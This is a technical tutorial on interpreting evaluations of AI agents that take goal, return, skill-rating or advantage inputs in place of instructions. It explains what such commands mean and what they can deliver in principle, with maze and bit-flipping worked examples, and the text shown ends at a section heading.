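# Goal and return inputs as substitutes for instruction when testing agents

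## Testing an agent that cannot be told what to do

Evaluators often want to see the best an AI system can do. They can prompt a chat model to try its hardest, take its time and use any method it likes. A chess program, game-playing agent or robot controller usually can't take such instructions. Besides its observations, it may accept one extra input, such as a picture of the finished scene, a target score or a skill rating. The evaluator then has to request good performance by choosing a value for that input.

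Testing an agent with a goal or return input is easy, but the results are hard to interpret. If a controller fails to stack two blocks, it may be unable to stack blocks, or it may stack them well when the goal picture is more like those in its training. The main question about the method is whether a result shows what the agent can do or only which inputs its training covered.

### The vocabulary

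Reinforcement learning trains an agent through trial and reward. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm on tasks such as pushing a box across a table to a marked spot. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the angles and velocities of the joints and the positions, rotations and velocities of the objects. An *action* is what the agent does next, here four numbers, three for where the gripper should move and one for the gap between its two fingers. Each step brings a *reward*, which for the arm is −1 while the box is off the spot and 0 once it is there. The *return* is the total reward collected in one *episode*, a single run from start to finish, so a faster push earns a higher return. Many papers discount later rewards so that they count for less, but the plain total is enough here.

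A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns states into actions. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies or people, that produced the training data. The arm's behaviour policy was a noisier copy of the policy being trained. The behaviour policy for Maia-2, the chess model that Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) study in *Playing Dumb*, was a population of human players.

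A *goal* is a condition that a state either meets or fails. The arm meets its goal when the box lies within a fixed tolerance of a point in space, and the policy receives no description of the task except the position of that point. The point is a *conditioning input*, an extra input that changes a policy's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. The value it takes in one run is the *command*. The policy π(a | s, c) gives the probability of action a in state s under command c. *Waypoint Transformer* (2023) uses one conditioning variable for both goals and desired returns. A skill rating can also be a conditioning input, as in Maia-2, which accepts one of 11 rating bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. When the command is a return, the *target return* is the one commanded and the *achieved return* is the one obtained.

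*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) includes the prompting technique among the elements that describe an evaluation. For an agent that takes a goal or target return instead of instructions, that input should also be included. Two scores obtained with different goals or target returns come from different tests, even if the agent and the task are identical.

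### What a command leaves out

A coordinate can't tell an agent to try its hardest. The arm's command specifies where the box should end up, and training has already determined how much time or force the arm will use to get it there. A target return specifies an amount to achieve, even though higher returns are better. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, want agents that hit the amount exactly, for example game opponents that match a beginner. They measure error as the absolute difference between target and achieved return, so exceeding the target counts as error. Maia-2's rating input is even less like a request for effort, because it specifies the level of human player whose moves the model should reproduce, including mistakes.

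Exceptions are hard to express too. A person can say "clear the table, but leave the hot pan", whereas a goal picture shows one final arrangement without indicating which parts of it matter. *Rearrangement* (2020), which sets out a household tidying challenge for robots, notes that a picture doesn't show where hidden objects should go and makes it awkward to ask for one object to be put inside another. *FoAM* (2024) adds that different tasks can end in identical pictures, so the robot can do something its user didn't intend.

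An evaluator can also tell a chat model that any method is allowed, to try to free it from its usual way of working. A command neither allows nor forbids a method, so the agent uses whichever one its training favoured. The agent also cannot ask what the evaluator meant. In *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025) gave robots a way to detect an ambiguous request and resolve it in words, and average success rose from 69.6% to 97.1%.

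Designers accept these losses partly because goal pictures are easy to get. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (2023) explains that the last frame of any recorded trial can serve as one, whereas large amounts of data with worded instructions are hard to get. Worded instructions also have limits, since a sentence leaves vague the geometry that a picture specifies. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that does accept worded style prompts, and its tests include a prompt to attack the king at any cost. If the model's strength drops under that prompt, a tester cannot tell from the drop alone whether the model is faithfully attacking or simply playing badly.

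### Capability and propensity

*Capability* is what an agent can do under some command, or under a limited and stated intervention such as a little extra training. *Propensity* is what it tends to do under the commands and situations it meets in use. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, separate the two by their effect on success. More capability always helps, while a propensity can be too strong or too weak. One of their test items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second offer is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). An agent that can do the arithmetic can still miss it by being too cautious or not cautious enough.

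Both notions have a simple form in terms of the command. Let u(τ) be the evaluator's score for an episode τ. *Conditioned performance* is the average score under a stated command:

V(c) = E[ u(τ) | c ]

Capability, as seen through the input, is the best conditioned performance over all the commands that the input accepts:

V* = max over c of V(c)

For propensity, let b(τ) measure the behaviour of interest, which may be the score itself or something else, such as whether the agent broke anything. Let q(c) be the share of runs in use that carry command c. Then

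P = Σ q(c) · E[ b(τ) | c ], summed over c

The evaluator has to fix u beforehand and keep it the same for every command. Goal-taking agents, however, usually learn from a reward that changes with the goal. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) expresses this objective as an expected return over goals drawn from a distribution. An evaluator who maximized such a reward over goals would get a perfect score immediately by commanding a goal that the agent already meets when the episode starts.

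A hypothetical agent walks a maze of ten by ten cells. It learned from recordings of people walking the same maze, and it takes the coordinates of a cell as its command. The evaluator wants to know whether it can collect a coin. The agent collects the coin in 90% of episodes when the command is the coin's own cell, 50% when it is a cell further along the same corridor, and 10% when it is the exit. V* is therefore at least 0.9. If people using the agent send it to the exit 70% of the time, to the corridor cell 20% and to the coin 10%, its propensity to collect the coin is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.26.

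Even the true V* is only a lower bound on ability, and an evaluator may not find it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) face the same difficulty with language models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They count a model as having a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, and they concede that this makes absence hard to show, since a better prompt may exist that nobody has found. For the maze agent, an evaluator can avoid this search problem by trying all hundred cells. The more serious problem is that there may be no input that elicits the ability, because the network may have learned facts about the maze that it doesn't use for any coordinate. Greenblatt and colleagues accept this limit in their definition, which excludes capabilities that only fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) would bring out. Maia-2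 has this limit by design, since even the highest rating an evaluator can set is a setting for human moves.

An estimate of V* can also be too high. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time under each of a hundred commands, and the evaluator runs each command ten times. The chance that the agent succeeds nine or more times under at least one command is about two in three. The evaluator can correct for this by running the command with the most successes again in fresh episodes and reporting only the results from those episodes.

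The evaluator can also accidentally supply the ability being tested. Greenblatt and colleagues, for example, rule out a translation prompt that contains a French–English dictionary. In a maze, a single coordinate cannot encode the route, but an evaluator who gives the agent a new coordinate at every step can end up solving the maze for it.

### Four explanations of a poor result

On one common philosophical account, being able to do something means succeeding at it if one tries, so failure counts against ability only if the agent tried. An agent that takes no instructions cannot be asked to try. The tester has to use a goal or return input to prompt the attempt instead, and this can go wrong in several ways.

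Suppose the evaluator now sends the maze agent to a far corner behind a door, and counts a run as a success if the agent arrives within 40 steps. It fails in all 20 runs. A single failure would have been weak evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed test item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because chance variation or ambiguous wording can produce it. The evaluator has also checked that the walk takes only 30 steps, so the goal can be reached within the limit. Return commands need a similar check, because not every target return is attainable from a given situation, as *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) points out. The repeated failure therefore needs an explanation, and four different facts about the agent would each produce it.

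The agent may lack the ability. If it never learned to open doors, it will stop at every door in the maze, whatever cell the evaluator names. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls such a capability absent, meaning the model needs training to acquire it, and distinguishes it from a latent one, which prompting or steering can bring out.

The agent may also fail because training did not cover the command. It opens doors on its way to other rooms, but nobody in the recordings walked from this starting point to that corner. *Coverage* is how often training paired a given command with a given situation, and here it is zero. The network still produces an action, as it would for any coordinates, but it was never trained to choose the right one in this case. High target returns can easily have the same problem. The method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) trains only on returns in its stored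 episodes, so a command to exceed the highest of them always falls outside the training data.

The agent may also ignore the command. If nearly every recorded walk ended at the exit, a network that always heads for the exit will predict the recordings well without using the coordinates. Tanaka and colleagues report something similar in the Decision Transformer, a network that takes the target return as part of its input sequence. The target hardly influenced its actions, and the returns it achieved were far from the targets.

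A high score is no evidence that a robot follows commands if the scene alone reveals the task. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports results for a robot policy with its worded instruction removed. When ten tasks shared a scene, success fell to roughly 10%, the rate expected by chance. When each scene revealed its task, success rose by about 2.7 percentage points.

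Finally, the command may mean something other than the evaluator supposes. If every recorded walk lasted 60 steps, and training labelled each walk with the cell where it ended, then the coordinates mean "be in this cell at step 60". The agent wanders, opens the door and arrives at step 60, which is 20 steps after the evaluator ended the test. The evaluator is therefore judging success by a different function from the one used in training. According to *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, a goal gets its meaning both from the function that decides whether the agent has achieved it and from the policy that pursues it.

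Target returns have a similar problem. Commands for very high returns may "count on luck", as *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) puts it in its review of earlier work. In the three-way offer above, only the 1% gamble can pay 500 dollars. An agent with a target of 500 would be right to take the gamble every time, and would average 5 dollars.

In the maze, three further tests separate the four cases.

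| If the agent... | Another cell behind a door, often visited in the recordings, 40 steps allowed | Several different cells, paths compared | The same corner, 60 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| lacks the ability | fails | paths differ | fails |
| was not trained on this command | succeeds | paths differ | fails |
| ignores the command | fails | paths are the same | fails |
| attaches another meaning to the command | fails | paths differ | succeeds |

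In real agents, the causes can occur together, and one can lead to another. If the recordings rarely vary the destination, for example, coverage is thin and training does little to make the network use the coordinates. Lack of ability is the least certain of the four verdicts because no test in the table confirms it directly. Evaluators reach it only when the other tests find nothing, and one who had not thought of the 60-step reading would have wrongly reached it. Testing therefore starts with finding out what the input was trained to mean.

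## Establish what the input was trained to mean

An input's name is a poor guide to its meaning. Two robots may both accept a goal position, though one learned the quickest way there and the other learned to imitate how people moved in recordings that ended there. The difference comes from how the training data was labelled and how the labels were used. An evaluator can usually find this information in the paper or the code before running any test.

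### Goals learned through values

A *value function* V(s) estimates how much reward an agent will collect from state s onwards. An ordinary value function serves one task. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) added the goal as a second argument, so that V(s, g) estimates the future reward from state s when the agent pursues goal g. Q(s, a, g) estimates the same reward when the agent takes action a first and pursues g from then on. In each state, the agent can then choose the action with the highest Q value for the commanded goal.

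Each goal has its own reward function. In the grid worlds that Schaul and colleagues used, the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal cell and 0 for every other step. A discount factor slightly below 1 reduces the value of that reward with each step of delay. The discount factor drops to 0 at the goal, so nothing after arrival counts. With a factor of 0.9, a cell next to the goal has a value of 1, a cell two steps away 0.9 and a cell three steps away 0.81. The command g therefore means "reach g in as few steps as possible".

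The agent learns these values with the Bellman update, which works out the value of an action from the value of the state it leads to. After action a has taken the agent from s to s′, the update for goal g is

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, g) + α · [ r_g + γ_g · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g) ]

Here r_g is the reward for goal g, γ_g is the discount factor, and α sets how far one update moves the estimate. Taking the maximum means assuming that the agent will take the best action it knows of in s′, whatever the person or policy that produced the data did next. The update also works for any goal, including goals nobody was pursuing at the time, so a single step through the maze can train Q for all hundred cells.

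A network could simply take the state and the goal together as one long input. Schaul and colleagues preferred a *two-stream* design, in which one network turns the state into a short list of numbers φ(s), another turns the goal into a list ψ(g) of the same length, and the value is their dot product:

V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g)

Training had two stages. The first laid out the known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and found a short list of numbers for each row and column whose products reproduced the table. The second trained the two networks to produce those lists from the states and goals. This was about ten times faster than training the whole network at once. For the ten-by-ten maze, the table would hold 10,000 values, and lists of seven numbers would compress it to 1,400. The lists also give values for states and goals that were never paired in training,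 because each state's list is learned from other goals and each goal's list from other states.

Schaul and colleagues tested this on new goals, scoring a policy 0 if it did no better than random moves and 1 if it was optimal. In a small room with deadly lava, they trained on a random half of the cells as goals and tested on the other half, and the policies were good enough to be useful. When they trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested on goals in the fourth, the score was only about 0.24. Training had included the fourth room's cells as states but never as goals, and the network's two streams shared some layers, so part of what it had learned about the room carried over. With the Bellman update above, the agent generalised well after training on about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs, but it never reached the optimal score.

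Small choices in the reward change what the command means. In these grid worlds, an agent could pass through the goal cell and leave without penalty. The robot arm that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained loses a point for every step that the box is off its target, and they judged success at the end of the episode, so its command means "put the box there and leave it there". Chemical plants need the same kind of command because a controller must bring a temperature to its set value and hold it. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes goal-conditioned learning as a way for one policy to serve many such set values. An evaluator who checks only the final position would wrongly fail an agent that had learned only to reach the goal.

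### Relabelling a failed episode

An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal may never reach it, and then it has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent flipping at random will practically never find the right one.

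Hindsight experience replay addresses this problem by *relabeling* the episode, or storing it a second time as if the outcome it reached had been the goal. Suppose a row of four bits starts at 0000, the goal is 1111, and the agent makes four flips. The table lists the reward after each flip.

| Flip | Row afterwards | Reward for goal 1111 | Reward for goal 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
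| bit 3 | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| bit 1 | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
| bit 4 | 0011 | −1 | 0 |

Under the original goal, every step of the episode fails. Relabelled with 0011 as the goal, the episode contains a success, and the Bellman update can work backwards from it. Without discounting, flipping bit 4 in state 0010 is worth 0. If any other episode shows that flipping bit 3 turns 0000 into 0010, that flip is worth −1 + 0 = −1 at the start. Flipping bit 1 first, as the agent did, is worth −3. The agent therefore learns to reach 0011 in two flips, although its only successful episode took four.

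In the experiment, a standard Q-learning network solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. On the robot arm, the best substitute goals were states reached later in the same episode, with four or eight relabelled copies for each ordinary one. This was the only choice of goals that nearly solved the task of sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach.

Relabelling also affects which commands training covers, because it adds commands only for outcomes the agent reached. The commands that were set deliberately are usually easy to look up. For example, when the arm had to lift a box, its target heights were between 10 and 45 centimetres. A command for 60 centimetres would mostly test how well the policy generalises beyond its training.

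The reward can also produce behaviour that looks like inability. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried rewards that rose as the box came closer to the target, and the arm solved none of the tasks. Such rewards penalise pushing the box the wrong way, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

### Returns as commands

A value function takes an action and predicts a return. *Upside-down reinforcement learning* swaps the two, so the agent takes a desired return and produces an action. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019), a command consists of a return to earn and a *horizon*, the number of steps in which to earn it.

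With little data and few states, the agent could use counts to turn a command into action probabilities. It would find every stretch of recorded experience that starts in the current state, lasts the commanded number of steps and earns the commanded return. Each action's probability would be the share of those stretches that start with that action.

In a small example from Srivastava and colleagues, action a₁ gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the only move gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Action a₂ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode immediately. Commanding a return of 1 in one step produces a₂, while commanding a return of 1 in two steps produces a₁. Commanding a return of 2 in one step, the highest return possible here, also produces a₁, but the whole episode still totals 1 because of the last move. That command covers only the first step, so an evaluator who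 used it to get the best whole episode would have asked for the wrong thing. In their experiments, they trained only on stretches that ran to the end of an episode, so the target return covered all the reward still to come.

Counting fails when situations rarely repeat exactly, so a network takes over. Its training minimizes a supervised loss:

L = − Σ over episodes, Σ over steps, log π(a_t | s_t, R)

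For each recorded step, the network receives the state s_t and the return R that followed in the recording, and is trained to give the recorded action a_t a high probability. This is imitation with the return as an extra input. In *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022), a command with only the return gives a reward-conditioned policy, and an empty command gives *behavioural cloning*, which is plain imitation of the data.

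Nothing in this loss favours a high return. An episode that earned 5 trains the agent to act well for a target of 5. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* describes mediocre actions as "optimal" supervision for a mediocre policy. The command is also exact by default, so a target of 50 means the actions that went with a return of 50, not 50 or more. Other readings are possible only if the agent is trained on them. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) mentions commands for "more than" a given reward in "at most" a given number of steps. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents on commands that state a relation between a number and the return, though only on a simple choice between options and on balancing a pole.

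Even when two papers use returns in the same way, their highest published settings can differ. Srivastava and colleagues kept the best episodes so far and, for the final test, set the target to the average return of the top few. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* kept a running distribution of high targets and tested at one standard deviation above its mean, which is a more ambitious command. Srivastava and colleagues warn that their agent may not obey commands for low returns, because keeping only the best episodes meant it saw low returns only early in training. If such an agent plays well when told to score 20, the likely reason is this gap in its training data.

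*Reward-Conditioned Policies* also found that results were substantially worse when the target was appended to the state than when the network multiplied its internal layers by values computed from the target. The multiplication makes the target harder to ignore, so an evaluator who suspects that an agent is ignoring its command should check whether the agent's network uses it.

### The Decision Transformer's moving target

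Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the same idea to a transformer, the kind of network behind chat models. It reads the recent part of an episode as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions, and predicts the next action. The *return-to-go* is the total reward from a given step to the end of the episode. Training can calculate it because the recording already contains the rest of the episode. A live episode has no such record, so the evaluator supplies a target and a short loop keeps it up to date:

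1. The evaluator sets the target return and the environment supplies the first state.
2. The network chooses an action from the recent targets, states and actions.
3. The environment returns a reward and a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the target, adds the new values to the sequence and goes back to step 2.

If the target is 90 and the first action earns 10, the network next receives 80, because in training the number always stood for the reward still to come.

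Subtracting rewards from the target can also push it outside the range seen in training. A penalty of 5 raises a target of 200 to 205, which is impossible to reach if 200 was the highest achievable return. Srivastava and colleagues ran into this problem in a lunar-landing game and capped the target at an estimate of the maximum return. Similarly, an agent that earns little early on reaches the last few steps with a large target, and few training recordings combine such a large target with so little time left. A test report should therefore state the rule for updating the target as well as its starting value.

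Past actions also affect the agent's behavior. When Chen and colleagues gave the network only the current step, its score on the video game Pong fell from 106 to 2.5, where 100 is a professional player's score. They suggest that the history helps the network identify which policy produced the actions. If so, the history is a second conditioning input that the evaluator did not mean to set. An agent that takes over from a weak player in mid-game might keep playing badly despite a high target.

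Chen and colleagues also tested whether a high target just makes the agent copy the best recordings. They compared the Decision Transformer with behavioural cloning trained on only the top 10% of the data by return. On simulated walking and reaching tasks with plenty of data, the average scores were almost equal (56.1 and 56.7). On four Atari games with little data, the Decision Transformer did much better, scoring 267.5 against 28.5 on Breakout. With so few good episodes to copy, it seems to have learned from the poor ones too.

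### The policy that return conditioning learns

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the supervised loss has a known solution. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive it from Bayes' rule. Writing β for the behaviour policy, the learned policy is

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

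The fraction compares how often the return R followed action a in a given state with how often R occurred in that state overall. Actions that R followed more often than average become more probable than they were under the behaviour policy, and those it followed less often become less probable.

Suppose that at one junction in the maze, 90% of the recorded walkers turned left and 10% turned right. Of those who turned left, 10% went on to collect the coin, and of those who turned right, 60% did. The coin pays 1 and nothing else pays anything, so the evaluator sets the target return to 1. Overall, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 15%, of the walkers collected the coin. The formula gives

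- left: 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.15 = 0.6
- right: 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.15 = 0.4

The agent still turns left most of the time, although turning right is six times as likely to lead to the coin. If the rest of each walk goes as it did in the recordings, the agent collects the coin in 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 30%, of its episodes. That is twice the walkers' rate and half the rate it would reach by always turning right. The agent has learned the command correctly, and there is no higher target to set.

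An episode usually contains many choices, and the reweighting applies to each, so the total effect can be large. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent had to pick up a key and later reach a door. Random movement succeeded in 3.1% of episodes. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% and plain behavioural cloning in 1.6%.

P(R | s, a) depends on what the recorded people or policies did after action a. If walkers who opened a door usually got lost behind it, opening the door gets little weight, even if a competent agent would find the coin there in three steps. With the same data, the Bellman update takes a maximum, so it values opening the door by the best continuation that any of the data support.

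The formula is undefined when coverage is zero, because P(R | s) is then zero too. How much a return command can deliver in principle depends on chance in the environment as well as on coverage.

### Skill ratings

Chess models that take a rating use almost the same loss, with the rating in place of the return. For each position in a record of human games, the network receives the rating of the player to move and is trained to predict the move that player made. The loss doesn't depend on whether the move was good. If 40% of players in a rating band overlook a fork, a perfectly trained model given a rating in that band will overlook it 40% of the time.

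Bayes' rule also applies to a rating command, which gives extra weight to moves that are more common among players at that level than among players in general. Unlike a return, which describes how the recording turned out, a rating is fixed before the game begins and describes the player.

An evaluator can ask only for the rating levels that the input distinguishes. Maia-2's input groups players into rating bands and doesn't distinguish between players in the same band. The top band includes everyone rated 2000 or above. Since players become rarer as ratings rise, the highest setting probably reflects players not far above 2000 more than it reflects grandmasters.

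Allie, another chess model trained on records of human games, has a continuous scale. It learns one token (here, a list of numbers that the network reads as part of its input) for weak play and one for strong play, and it represents a player's rating by a mixture of the two:

rating input = λ · weak + (1 − λ) · strong

The weight λ falls from 1 to 0 as the rating rises, so a player halfway up the scale gets the average of the two tokens. An evaluator can request any rating in between, and every game in the training data helps shape both tokens. Because the tokens are shared, the model's behavior at the strong end of the scale, where games are scarce, depends partly on what it learned from weaker players, so being able to request any rating doesn't show that the training data covers all ratings equally well.

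### Labels for better-than-usual actions

A return measures a whole episode, good and bad actions together. An *advantage* measures a single action, as the difference between the return expected after taking it and the return usually expected from that state. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* tried both as inputs and found the advantage more effective.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has since used advantages at a much larger scale in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). Its robot policy turns camera images and a task described in words into movements. The policy also takes a yes-or-no label that marks an action as better than usual. The training data include human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by people who took over when it went wrong. Amin and colleagues first train a value function on all these data to predict how long the robot still needs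 to finish the task. They then use its predictions to label the recorded actions.

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 400 more steps to finish, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The robot has come 80 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps, so the advantage is 30 steps. If the later prediction had been 380, the advantage would have been −30. The advantage is then converted to a yes-or-no label, and the policy trains on all the data, including the bad actions, with that label as an input.

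A positive label means "act as the recorded policies did when they did better than usual", and what counts as usual depends on the data. If the recordings are clumsy, the label may mark actions that are only slightly less clumsy. Each round of the method adds new attempts and retrains the value function, so the same label can stand for better actions after the third round than after the first. A tester who compares two versions of such a robot under the same positive label may therefore be giving them different commands.

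An exponent, written here as w, can strengthen the label's effect:

new policy ∝ β(a | s) · [ β(a | s, better) / β(a | s) ]^w

With w = 1, this is the policy that the network learned for the positive label. The junction shows what a larger w does, if collecting the coin stands in for "better". The unlabelled policy turns right 10% of the time and the labelled one 40%, a ratio of 4. For left, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds. Setting w = 2 squares these ratios, and the new policy turns right 80% of the time. The weights and the label are the same for both values of w, so the exponent belongs in the test report next to the command.

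On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry, Amin and colleagues report that their full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains come from the whole training procedure, including new data collected on the robots, so they don't show how much the label alone contributes.

### Achieving an outcome or reproducing what went with it

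Depending on its training, an agent may respond to an input by trying to achieve an outcome or by reproducing the behaviour that accompanied that outcome, mistakes included. The kind of input doesn't show which of these the agent was trained to do. Relabelling doesn't either, because both kinds of training use it.

When the four-bit episode was relabelled with 0011 and given to a Bellman update, it helped the agent find the two-flip route. *Goal-conditioned supervised learning* instead uses the same relabelled episode with the supervised loss, which makes it an example of how to reach 0011 from 0000. That example begins by flipping bit 1, which the agent later has to flip back. If most recordings that reached 0011 contained such detours, the trained agent will make them too. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* treats this method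 as upside-down reinforcement learning with a fixed horizon. The maze agent could also have learned from a fixed horizon to treat a cell's coordinates as "be here at step 60".

This distinction affects how to interpret a poor score. If the agent was trained to find the best way to reach a goal, and training covered that goal well, failure is evidence that the agent lacks the ability, or at least that training didn't find a good way to reach the goal. If the agent was trained to copy the behavior that accompanied an outcome, a poor score may reflect accurate copying. For example, a chess model set to 1100 should lose to strong players, and the agent at the junction should usually turn left. Such an agent may have abilities that its commands don't bring out, but the score can't show whether it does.

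Advantage labels lie between the two. The policy still copies recorded actions, but a value function scores each one separately, so a detour can get a negative label even in an episode that ended well. How many mistakes this removes depends on how well the value function detects them.

| Input | Training signal | Meaning of a command | Meaning of the highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, with a value function (including hindsight replay) | Bellman update on a reward for that goal | Reach this goal as fast as possible, and stay there if the reward requires it | None, because goals have no order |
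| Goal, with supervised learning | Recorded actions, labelled with the state reached | Act as in recordings that ended here | None, because goals have no order |
| Return and horizon (upside-down reinforcement learning) | Recorded actions, labelled with the return that followed and the time it took | Act as in recordings that earned this much in this time | Act as in the best recordings; beyond them, the network extrapolates |
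| Return-to-go (Decision Transformer) | Recorded actions, labelled with the reward still to come | Act as in recordings that went on to earn this much | Act as in the best recordings; beyond them, the network extrapolates |
| Skill rating (Maia-2, Allie) | Human moves, labelled with the player's rating | Move as players of this rating move | Move as the strongest players in the data move, mistakes included |
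| Advantage label (Amin and colleagues) | Recorded actions, labelled by a value function as better than usual or not | Act as the recorded policies did when they did better, or worse, than usual | Better than usual for the data, which may still be poor |

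## Work out what a command can deliver in principle

An evaluator who knows what an input means can often work out, before running the agent, how well a perfectly trained agent would do under a given command. Even a perfectly trained agent can do far worse under that command than the best policy its training data supports.

### How far below its target an agent can fall

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on the gap between the target return and the average achieved return. The limit applies when the agent has learned its return command perfectly, as the Bayes formula describes, and episodes have H steps with rewards between 0 and 1.

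The theorem requires coverage, near-determinism and consistent targets. Coverage means that, from every starting state, at least a share α of the recorded episodes earn exactly the target return. Near-determinism means that each action in a given state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most ε. Starting states may still vary at random. Consistent targets fall by each reward earned, as they do in the Decision Transformer's loop. The cap that Srivastava and colleagues used in their lunar-landing game breaks this last condition whenever the cap takes effect.

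Under these conditions,

average target return − average achieved return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

The limit is proportional to ε because only chance can make the two returns differ. In a fully deterministic environment, ε is 0 and the agent reaches every target that meets the coverage condition.

The term 1/α comes from the training data. Suppose something unusual happens on 0.1% of steps, and 5% of recorded episodes earn the target return. If the unusual events are lucky, they will be concentrated in those episodes. At any given step, they can affect up to 0.1/5, or 2%, of the episodes from which the agent learns this command. The agent then copies actions that worked only because of luck.

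H appears twice because the agent can be unlucky at any of H steps and can lose up to H points each time. For 20-step episodes with the values above, the limit is 0.001 × 22 × 400, or 8.8 points out of a possible 20. If ε is ten times smaller, the limit is 0.88 points. Because the limit describes the worst case, it is useful only when it is small. If an agent still misses its target by a wide margin then, either it has not learned the command properly or the evaluator has misjudged one of the conditions.

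An agent can also miss its target even when no agent could have done better. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' simplest example, there is only one action. With ε set to 0.1, that action yields a return of 1 in 10% of episodes and 0 in the rest. An agent given a target of 1 therefore averages 0.1, as would any other agent.

The theorem also shows that a return command gives exactly the optimal policy if the environment is deterministic, the data contain the target return from every starting state, and the target equals the best return achievable from that state. In a deterministic environment, a sequence of actions that earned a return once will earn it every time, so every recorded episode with the best return is a correct demonstration. In practice, the evaluator still has to know the best return to choose the target.

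### Good returns can be too rare to learn from

The guarantee of an optimal policy requires only that α be above zero, and it doesn't cover how much data the agent needs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show how large that amount can be, using a deterministic environment in which the first action commits the agent to one of two paths. On the better path, a scoring action earns 1 point each time, and the behaviour policy chooses it 10% of the time. On the worse path, the scoring action earns half a point each time, and the behaviour policy chooses it 50% of the time.

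On the better path, a return of 5 requires five scoring actions in a row, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. On the worse path, it requires ten in a row, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Most of the recorded returns of 5 therefore came from the worse path, so an agent given a target of 5 nearly always takes that path.

The agent takes the better path only if its target return is above H/2, since half a point per step cannot add up to more than that. Returns above H/2 occur with probability at most 10^(−H/2). For a horizon of 20 steps, this is 10⁻¹⁰, or at most one expected occurrence in ten billion recorded episodes. Any dataset of realistic size therefore has zero coverage of every useful target.

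The Bellman update avoids this difficulty here because it learns from single steps. About one episode in twenty (0.5 × 0.1) takes the better path and then the 1-point action at least once, which is enough to learn that action's value. The update can then calculate that repeating the action would give a high return, although no recorded episode did so.

Even when the target occurs in the data, learning it can take a lot of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the extra loss from having a finite dataset. The bound is proportional to 1/α and shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data.

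The researchers tested the coverage problem on a simulated point that moves around a plane with a goal region in the centre. The recordings came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. The researchers scored this same walk with different rewards, so only the returns attached to it changed. Return-conditioned agents did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, but struggled when it was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. When each step in a surrounding ring also earned a reward of −1, the agents could not earn a positive return. A random walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring than in the goal, so the recordings contained few positive returns, if any.

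A value-based agent isn't always the better choice in practice. On 25 human recordings of a simulated pen-handling task, return-conditioned agents beat the value-based ones, which were often unstable with so little data. With 5,000 expert recordings, the value-based agents recovered. On mazes where the recorded behaviour was highly random, they did far better than the return-conditioned agents.

### A command to succeed that works half the time

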